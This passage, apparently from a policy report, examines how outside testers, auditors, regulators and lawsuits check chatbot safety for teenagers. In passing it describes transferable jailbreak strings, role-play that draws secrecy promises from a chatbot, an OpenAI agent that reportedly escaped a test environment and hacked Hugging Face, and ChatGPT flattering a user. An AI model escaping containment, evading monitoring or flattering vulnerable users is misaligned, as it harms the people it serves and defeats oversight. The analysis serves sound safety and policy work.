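On self-harm, the outside tests conflict with each other. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT didn't generally provide methods, while CCDH reported that it recommended ways to self-harm and household items that can serve as poison. The two groups may have asked different questions, pushed harder or less hard after a refusal, or counted different answers as harmful. OpenAI could also have changed the model between the tests. A parent who saw only one study would get quite a different idea of the risk from a parent who saw only the other, so "outside testing" can't serve as a single standard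 for checking a company's figures.

Sometimes a company's figure and an outsider's are both right, but readers learn more from seeing them together. According to OpenAI's October report, teenagers stopped chatting soon after a break reminder in nearly half of the conversations where one appeared. Common Sense Media saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none in three-hour sessions split between several chats. The reminders may work quite well when they appear, but a teenager who keeps starting new chats might never see one.

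### What outsiders can't see

Real teenagers in trouble don't often write like test personas. They might mention a bad week between two chemistry questions and never say the word "suicide". An explicit test may therefore be too easy for a chatbot, which makes a failure more worrying. But testers also compress months of distress into an hour, which few real conversations do.

Testing with new accounts causes a related problem. OpenAI describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. A tester who opens an account and describes a crisis straight away gives it very little to combine. A teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year might get more protection, but might not if all the earlier chats were about homework.

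The test of age estimation has the same problem. Testers who had registered as 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, mentioning middle school and saying that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved them into the teen mode, though it sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13. But OpenAI's software also uses how long an account has existed, so a week may be too short. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its error rates.

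Outside testers can also be campaigners. CCDH campaigns for tougher rules, and its earlier research is helping Oregon with a lawsuit against OpenAI, Newsroom America reported. Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's safety, though OpenAI is among its funders. It acknowledges that it didn't calculate how often its graders agreed with each other, and it says its overall ratings are a matter of judgment. A severe harm that occurs even "infrequently" is enough for an "Unacceptable Risk" rating, so parents can't tell from the label whether ChatGPT is slightly or far below the standard.

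A grader's opinions matter less when a test measures something anyone could check, such as whether a reply names a hotline or whether a parent's phone receives an alert. Those results deserve more trust than a verdict that a reply was "harmful" or sounded too friendly, unless the testing group publishes the reply so that readers can decide for themselves.

Neither group knows how often any of this happens to real teenagers, which only OpenAI can count.

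### What an auditor with both kinds of evidence could do

Company data can show how common a kind of conversation is and what the company's systems did about it, while outside tests can show that a failure is possible on the product a child uses and that a promised feature doesn't always work. An independent auditor with access to both, like the one Meta has accepted for Facebook and Instagram, could answer questions that require combining them.

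The auditor could start by tracing the missing alerts through OpenAI's records. For each test account, the records should show whether the parent's link was active, whether the software flagged the conversation, whether an employee decided against an alert, and whether an alert was sent but never arrived. A failure at each step would need a different fix. OpenAI and Common Sense Media currently disagree about whether the links were active, and the public can't see what happened at the other steps.

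The auditor would also need to look at conversations that the software didn't flag. Suppose teenagers with linked accounts disclose a crisis in 1,000 conversations in one month. The software flags 300 of them, employees approve alerts for 200, and 190 of those alerts arrive within an hour. The company could truthfully announce that 95% of its alerts arrive within an hour, although parents heard that quickly about only 19% of the crises. Nobody could estimate the total number of crises without searching a sample of the unflagged conversations, which are private and can't be seen by outside testers. The auditor would also have to read a sample of the 100 flagged conversations that didn't lead to alerts, because employees may have been right not to send some of them.

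Swapping graders would be cheaper. OpenAI's graders could score a few hundred replies from each outside study, and the outside researchers could score replies from OpenAI's tests, with neither side knowing whose test a reply came from. If both sides gave the same replies similar marks, the gap between 1.3% and 41% would have to come from the questions or the version of ChatGPT. If the marks differed, that would show that the two sides disagree about what counts as harmful, which more testing wouldn't resolve.

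Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI to share its internal safety results and give independent evaluators access to products before and after release. That would help, but access to data selected by the company would reveal less than an audit, because the company could leave out the conversations its software missed. Even in a full audit, OpenAI's records might show that an alert reached a parent's phone, but someone would have to ask the family whether the parent read it and whether it helped.

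## What regulators receive and what reaches the public

To trace OpenAI's missing alerts, an auditor would need a legal right to the company's records, and few governments have given anyone that right. The laws that require AI companies to report test results mainly cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. The laws about children and suicide mostly require policies and counts. State attorneys general have partly filled the gap with much older laws against deceiving consumers, which can punish a company for calling a product safe when its own evidence suggests otherwise.

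### Counting crisis referrals

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law probably also covers general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do and its exemptions are for narrow uses such as customer service. However, a California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted ChatGPT and similar products with Replika and Character.AI, whose makers market them as companions.

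California law requires a company to have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, and to publish the details online. The chatbot must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, the company must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data on its website. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still described these duties as existing law in April.

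The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 users who say they are thinking about suicide. One chatbot refers 9,000 of them to a crisis line and the other refers 2,000. The public will see only these totals, and many parents will conclude that the first chatbot is more dangerous. A company could also raise its count by giving out hotline numbers to people who don't need them, as ChatGPT did when Common Sense Media's testers asked about ADHD.

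An earlier version of the bill would have made more information public. According to another California Legislature analysis, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second figure is fairly close to a count of failures in real use. That version also required regular independent audits. The final law includes none of these requirements, and it limits the annual report to the items it lists, so a company that wanted to publish a failure rate would have to do so elsewhere. The law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although they no longer have to report the measurements.

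SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A family that sued could seek the company's test results through discovery, but other parents would have to wait for the case.

The chatbot laws in New York and Washington State are similar, and neither makes a company disclose how its chatbot did in a red-team test. New York's companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, but no report on how well either works. Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, will require companies to publish their crisis protocols and referral counts on their own websites when it takes effect in January 2027.

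### More than fifty deaths in one incident

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires companies to publish test results, but only for catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as the risk that a frontier model, one trained with an enormous amount of computing power, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a chatbot encouraged 60 teenagers to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations, the law would almost certainly not apply.

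Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results by the time they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They can publish all of this in a system card. OpenAI has to summarise its tests on biological weapons, but it includes its scores for self-harm and eating disorders among under-18s voluntarily and could leave them out of future system cards.

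California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Companies must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. Large developers also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the office will produce an annual report of anonymized, combined information about the incidents.

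Red-team findings would seldom reach the office as incidents. Most incident categories require actual harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

A law on children's safety could copy two features of SB 53. First, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Second, the reports are compulsory. The legislature had a good reason for this, having found that voluntary reporting by AI companies was not always "consistent and sufficient". Former consumer-protection officials made much the same complaint about OpenAI's mental-health figures.

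The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and also requires companies to publish summaries of results. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Incident reports are again confidential, and the act doesn't give private citizens a right to sue.

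New York's RAISE Act will let a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules under the act, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From 2028 the office must publish anonymized information about incidents each year, and it can add anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office might use this discretion to write about teenagers, but the act gives it no clear power to make companies supply the data.

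### Regulators who can ask questions

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, particularly harm to children, and how they make money from users' engagement. These orders are closer to a demand for red-team findings than anything in SB 243.

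The FTC used its power to study an industry, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It may publish a report, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published one on chatbots. It sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published a report in September 2024 that mostly described them as a group. At that pace, a child who was 13 when the FTC sent the chatbot orders would be 16 or 17 when the results came out, and parents still might not learn which company did worst.

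State attorneys general can also demand documents by subpoena. In June 2026, a group led by New York and California subpoenaed OpenAI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*, the group requested documents on user engagement, activities involving minors, and the company's internal policies for its models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating and pointed to safeguards that direct people in difficulty to real-world help. The states may now know much more than the public about how ChatGPT interacts with teenagers.

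The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, which includes red teaming. They must document the results and give them to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its signatories also send the AI Office a report with their evaluation results when they release a model, and publish a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

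The EU rules target "systemic" risks, which affect society on a large scale. The code singles out weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that damaged the mental health of many teenagers might qualify, but the company is the first to assess whether it does. The incident rules are broader, because a single death can be a serious incident. Under the code, a company that has good reason to think its model led to someone's death should tell the AI Office within ten days. The AI Office might therefore get a report if a European teenager died as Adam Raine did, but California's Office of Emergency Services would not get one for a similar death there.

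Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risks of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, the risks to children. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand documents and make a company pay for an expert's report. Parliament wrote the act for social media and search engines, so it covers a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its output, but may not cover one that only talks privately to one person. Ministers said in February 2026 that they would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties still wouldn't cover emotional dependence, because encouraging a lonely teenager to keep chatting isn't illegal.

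In October 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion chatbots: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The companies had to explain how they protect children from sexually explicit conversations and from encouragement of suicide and self-harm, or risk penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. After earlier notices about other online harms, the commissioner published summaries of the answers and named the companies. Such summaries can inform parents quickly, but a company's description of its safeguards doesn't show that they work.

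The table compares these laws and orders.

| Law or order | Everyday harm or catastrophe? | Test results, or policies and counts? | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Everyday | Policies and a count of referrals | An annual report from July 2027 | The data from that report, and details of the crisis protocol |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophe | Summarised results, policies and incidents | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks, in confidence | Summarised results and policies; combined incident data from 2027 |
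| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Summarised results, policies and incidents | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | Much the same, with combined incident data from 2028 |
| FTC orders | Everyday, especially to children | Answers about testing, monitoring and policies | The companies' answers, in confidence | Nothing yet, apparently |
| EU AI Act and code | Mainly large-scale, though one death can be an incident | Results, policies and incidents | Evaluation results and incident reports | Summaries where necessary |
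| UK Online Safety Act | Everyday, but not every chatbot | Risk assessments; Ofcom can demand more | Whatever it asks for | Summaries and transparency reports from some of the largest services |
| Australian notices | Everyday, especially to children | Answers about safeguards | The companies' answers | A summary, if the commissioner publishes one |

None of the seven requires companies to routinely publish how often their chatbots fail tests on self-harm, sexual content or emotional dependence. Regulators that can ask for these figures are best placed to get them, but they mostly receive them in confidence.

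### How a law against deception can force disclosure

SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For statements about teenagers' safety, states rely on general consumer-protection laws, which ban deceptive and unfair business practices.

A state claiming deception usually has to show that the company made a statement that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that mattered to their decisions. Leaving out an important fact can be enough if the omission makes what the company did say misleading. In many states, the attorney general doesn't have to prove intent to deceive.

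The maker of Juniper, the invented chatbot that promised some teenagers it would keep their self-harm secret, had no general duty to publish the 18% failure rate. The law would have made the company disclose the finding only if it wanted to keep making claims about safety. Once managers knew the rate, advertising Juniper to parents as "safe for teens" would have been risky. The company could have fixed the problem first, qualified the claim or dropped the advertisement.

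Unfairness is a separate charge that doesn't depend on an advertisement. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, lists failure to warn of ChatGPT's dangers as the first unfair practice. Florida argues that the public can't reasonably avoid the harms because OpenAI makes no effort to tell people about them. A company that had given clear warnings would have a better answer to this argument, but warnings wouldn't excuse every defect, especially in a product that children use.

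EPIC reported that Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to declare the company's marketing and distribution of the product a public nuisance. New Mexico succeeded with the same two kinds of claim against Meta.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

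Part of the deception the states allege is that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If a court agreed, a company could be held liable for misleading claims about its red-teaming as well as about its product.

*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it meets safety conditions, a demand that has little to do with teenagers.

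OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It conceded that no system can be perfect and promised to build more safeguards with experts' help. It also said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The last point is fair with respect to disclosure, because a judgment against OpenAI wouldn't oblige its competitors to publish anything.

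OpenAI might also argue that the states are describing an old product. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August. The states answer that it's far from clear the current version is less dangerous. The dispute would be easier to settle if OpenAI had published results from the same tests before and after the launch.

### Did the states use OpenAI's own disclosures?

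Florida's complaint used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, though less than a company lawyer might expect. To show that OpenAI had known about the dangers since at least 2023, Florida quoted the GPT-4 Technical Report, which acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida didn't mention that the same part of the report also described what OpenAI was doing about the problem. The complaint also quoted OpenAI's admission in 2025 that a version of GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

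Florida's factual allegations don't include OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The estimates might have helped Florida argue that the company knew how many vulnerable people used ChatGPT. But they would also have made OpenAI look less indifferent to users in crisis, because it had estimated how many there were.

Most of Florida's evidence came from people outside OpenAI, so the state would have had most of its case even if the company had published nothing. Florida cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, and complaints from families who had already sued. It also cited Steven Adler's finding that ChatGPT had agreed with Allan Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

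OpenAI staff co-wrote one of the studies that Florida cited against the company. In the four-week MIT Media Lab experiment, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less. This doesn't show that longer use made anyone lonely, because participants chose how long to use it and lonely people may chat more. Citing the study against OpenAI could make companies less willing to help researchers investigate possible harms.

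The October complaints also draw on OpenAI's own disclosures. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 August a coalition of attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), criticising it for running the test without its usual safeguards and for failing to check that the environment was isolated. The coalition said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection laws and demanded transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa and the seven other states sued ten weeks later, citing OpenAI's admissions about the incident, and that Iowa added a separate charge over how the company tests autonomous agents.

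### Candor or silence?

If a company publishes a bad test result while advertising its product as safe, a state can use the result and the advertisement together as evidence against it. The company can protect itself by dropping the advertisement, which is what the states want, or by not publishing the next bad result. A cautious lawyer who has read Florida's complaint might recommend both.

Under these laws, a company that tests its models and says nothing about the results can still be accused of failing to warn. A company also gains less by remaining ignorant of the risks, because Florida listed inadequate safety testing as a separate unfair practice. The state complained that OpenAI had squeezed months of tests on GPT-4o into a week to launch a day before Google.

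Vague statements may be legally safer for companies than either candor or silence. Courts often dismiss broad boasts as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable buyer would take literally. "Industry-leading" might count as puffery, while "we aim to notify parents within an hour" is specific enough to check. If lawsuits led companies to replace specific statements with vague ones, parents would learn less. The states are also challenging some fairly general claims, including that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", so their cases may show how much vagueness protects companies.

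So far, the suits haven't stopped OpenAI from publishing safety results. It published its first safety scores for under-18s in August 2026, two months after Florida sued and the other states sent their subpoena. The system card with those scores also included the new model's worse result on self-harm. OpenAI may have held back other findings because of the suits, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

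Consumer-protection suits are probably better at stopping false reassurance than at producing useful findings. They discourage companies from claiming more than their evidence supports, but a company can avoid that risk by saying very little. A law requiring every large chatbot company to publish results from the same tests would remove that option.

### What Congress might add

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still require more.

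Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give the regulator leverage when it asks for test results, because a company waiting for permission to launch has more reason to answer quickly than one already selling its product.

The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This comes closest to the access that an auditor of ChatGPT's alerts would need, because evaluators inside a company can ask about tests that outsiders don't know about. But evaluators looking for signs that a model could escape control might have no reason to review tests related to eating disorders. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against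 third parties, which seems more useful to a company hacked by an AI agent than to a teenager who confided in a chatbot. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

Congress has also considered bills about children. The GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and make companies check users' ages. Parents wouldn't need to interpret failure rates for companions their children couldn't use. But someone would still have to test whether the age checks stop a 13-year-old who claims to be 19, and parents would want to know the result.

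## How companies and outsiders can share findings

The laws that make AI companies report to regulators don't make them warn each other. Suppose testers discover that a long role-play gets their company's chatbot to promise secrecy to a suicidal teenager. The same role-play may work on other companies' chatbots, but those companies will have to discover the problem themselves, perhaps after a child has been hurt.

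### Why companies share too little

Companies train their chatbots on similar text with similar methods, so their products often have the same weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used software to find strings of odd characters that made small, freely downloadable models answer dangerous requests. They then tried the strings on commercial models, and the attacks worked 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. A company that hears about a competitor's flaw therefore knows what to test for, but it has to run the test to learn whether its own chatbot has the flaw.

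Sharing the tests themselves would save money. Suppose a set of test conversations about self-harm, written by clinicians in several languages, would cost $3 million and be worth $1 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $2 million by paying for it, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $2 million. Each would like the other four to pay. The companies also compete, so a manager may not want to help a rival fix a fault that is driving parents away.

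Outside ratings give companies a small incentive to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it had worked with various external testers.

Shared tests become less useful over time, because engineers who have the test conversations can train a chatbot to pass them. The companies could practise on half of the conversations and let a neutral organisation keep the other half secret and use it to test the chatbots.

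### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, by agreement. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to allow the tests, and both published what they found.

OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched its best model's perfect score on one test of keeping a password secret, but did worse than its reasoning models on jailbreaks. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more things up. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini would help with misuse such as making drugs and bioweapons, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Models from both companies sometimes endorsed harmful decisions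 by simulated users.

That last finding is the most relevant to people in crisis. OpenAI's own tests covered conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors and scheming, none of which is specifically about children.

The exercise was also a check on the tests. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models seemed worse than OpenAI's o3, but they were about level once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. In another test, Claude did very well when OpenAI replayed conversations that its red teamers had devised to trip up OpenAI's own models, but nobody had looked for conversations that would trip up Claude. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned readers against sweeping conclusions. Anthropic argued that designing such scenarios involves so many choices that no single team can cover them all.

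Cooperation between competitors is fragile, though. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's technical staff had broken the contract by using Anthropic's coding tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported that OpenAI had been systematically comparing Claude with its own models, including on self-harm and CSAM. OpenAI's spokesperson called evaluating other companies' systems "industry standard", according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

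Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted such tests to happen "more regularly". But OpenAI can use a record of how Claude answers a suicidal user both to compare safety and to build a competing product. A written agreement could specify which staff may see the replies and what they may do with them.

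### Meta tests its rivals in secret

Meta was running a much larger comparison that summer without telling the companies it was testing. WIRED reported in June 2026 that hundreds of contractors on a project called Cannes had opened accounts with birth dates that made them appear under 18 and sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. They copied the replies into spreadsheets.

The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* reports that one round of testing, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED saw a sheet of 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance. One contractor posed as a pregnant 13-year-old asking where to buy pills. The project was still active in April 2026.

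Character.AI said Meta's tests had violated its terms of service. Google said it hadn't approved the tests and didn't know their purpose, and that its own checks showed Gemini following its policies. OpenAI said it was looking into it. Meta defended the tests as "responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it doesn't train its models on competitors' answers. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* pointed out that the documents don't show what Meta did with those answers.

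Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, was troubled by Meta's long project using "dummy accounts masquerading as children". She worried that safety could become a cover for anticompetitive practices. Common Sense Media's researchers also pose as teenagers, and there is probably no other way to test what a chatbot says to them, but they publish their results and showed OpenAI a draft. If Meta's contractors found that a rival's chatbot had told a supposed 13-year-old something dangerous, Meta told neither the rival nor parents.

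If the companies had agreed to the tests and Meta had published the results, the rivals could have started repairs in August 2025, and the next round of tests would have shown whether the repairs worked. Parents could have compared three products on the same prompts. They would also have wanted Meta's results. Meta had reason to be nervous about those, because its red team had recorded the 66.8% failure rate two months earlier.

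An agreement would have helped the contractors, some of whom feared that they were producing or keeping abuse material. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the material didn't qualify as that, but the contractors should have had clear instructions from the start. With an agreement, the rivals could also have excluded the dummy accounts from their statistics, and their safety staff wouldn't have risked spending time on invented children.

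Secrecy's one real advantage is that it keeps a company from preparing for a test. Hotels and shops agree to visits from mystery shoppers without knowing who will come or when. AI companies could similarly agree with testers on the rules and a publication date, but let the testers choose which accounts to use and when to test.

Outsiders can also make such comparisons. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) in Canada tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with multi-step attacks, using the harm categories from a Canadian bill on social media safety.

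### Reporting illegal images made by testers

Companies can't share CSAM with each other to illustrate a weakness. When a company reports material that a test accidentally produced, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children forwards the report to the police. The police normally try to find the person behind the account and any child in the picture, but there may be no offender or child to find if the company's own tester generated the image.

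The Tech Coalition's reporting template states that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so that staff at the center can handle more urgent reports first. Without that information, an officer might seek a warrant for an account that belongs to a company's safety team.

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the center had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, mostly from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in data it had collected for training AI. Amazon didn't say where the material came from, so the center couldn't act on those reports. They didn't involve red teaming, but a report of a tester's image would be just as hard to interpret without an explanation.

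A report with "no typical victim" may still involve a real child, because a model may reproduce the face of a child whose abuse images were in its training data. Someone at the center therefore still has to look at testers' reports, even if they have lower priority.

### Legal permission to test

The template helps after an accident, but a company that deliberately tests whether its model can produce CSAM may be committing a crime. Britain has legislated for an exception through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill, announced in November 2025, which lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations to run such tests. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online, is an obvious candidate for authorisation. The government said it would convene experts to design safeguards, including ways to keep the material from leaking and to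 support the people who have to look at it.

Authorised testing should produce better evidence than substitutes that are lawful without authorisation, because testers can try what an offender would try. But the law permits this testing without requiring it, although the NSPCC, a British children's charity, wanted it to be mandatory. A British authorisation also doesn't protect an engineer in California, and a company that learns something alarming from an authorised test doesn't have to tell its competitors.

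Companies in other countries can still hire specialists for the lawful parts of the work. Thorn's *The Importance of Child Safety Red Teaming for Your AI Company* advertises sessions in which the non-profit's experts look for ways to misuse a model for grooming or sexual extortion. A specialist that tests several companies' models can learn which weaknesses the models share, but confidentiality may prevent it from telling the companies.

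### A safe harbor for researchers

Independent researchers can break a chatbot's terms of service by testing it. OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing. Read literally, they apply to Meta's contractors and to a university researcher who wants to know how ChatGPT answers a suicidal 14-year-old.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney had repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied films. The team had also heard from other researchers who chose less controversial subjects because they feared the consequences. The team acknowledged that these conversations left out people whom the rules had deterred altogether, so the problem could be larger than they knew.

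"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company wouldn't sue researchers who test its products in good faith, either for breaking its terms of service or under American laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend their accounts, let them appeal suspensions, and restore any account it had suspended by mistake.

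In return, researchers would have to respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Protection would depend on their conduct, regardless of who they were. A student who promptly reported the failures that Meta's contractors found could have qualified, but the contractors themselves probably would not have, because nobody told the three companies about the failures.

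One objection is that anyone caught seeking instructions for self-harm could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues replied that a company could judge the claim afterwards, by checking whether the person had followed the rules and reported the flaw. They also suggested letting universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance. This would be easier to administer but might exclude people without connections. Either way, they didn't want the company to have the final say on what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time.

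A company can promise not to take legal action against researchers, but it can't stop a prosecutor from charging them. Researchers working on CSAM would therefore still need a law like Britain's.

### Telling everyone who has the same flaw

A safe harbor makes reporting a flaw less risky, but the report still goes to one company. In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would fill in a standard form giving the system, its version, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which other systems might share it. Companies would accept reports on safety problems as well as security holes. A coordination center would then pass each report to every developer it might concern, much as existing centers do for flaws in software that many companies use.

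For example, a researcher who found that ChatGPT promised secrecy to a teenager who self-harms could file one report with the center, which would send it to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI. The center would have to be selective, because companies that received thousands of vague reports would soon stop reading them.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering invited researchers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous requests, mainly about weapons and cyberattacks. HackerOne, which runs such reward programs, published standard safe-harbor wording for AI research in January 2026. No large developer appears to have made both of the 2024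 promises in full, and the coordination center doesn't appear to exist yet. These measures still give less support to researchers who study emotional dependence than to those who study bioweapons.

### Inviting the public

Some organisations have opened red teaming to almost anyone. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, about 2,200 people held more than 17,000 conversations with models from eight companies, and the organisers accepted roughly 15% of these as showing a failure. The participants chose their own tactics, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use.

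*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three later exercises. In autumn 2024, 457 American adults enrolled in an online competition connected with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. The meal planner comes closest to the harms that worry parents, since a teenager with an eating disorder might well ask one for help.

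The organisers chose participants from the 30 highest scorers for an event at a security conference that October. The participants attacked products from four companies. WIRED reported in 2025 that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but that NIST never published the report it had prepared. The companies involved may have learned a good deal, but their competitors and the public did not learn of the findings until WIRED reported them.

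In the third exercise, Singapore's government invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in their own languages. It has since used the data to work on new tests. Members of the public probably help most with this kind of testing, because a tester from Jakarta may notice an insult that a grader in California would miss. The same should be true of the slang teenagers use to hint at self-harm. But organisers can't ask 14-year-olds to spend a weekend talking to a chatbot about suicide, and adult volunteers aren't clinicians.

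### When cooperation looks like collusion

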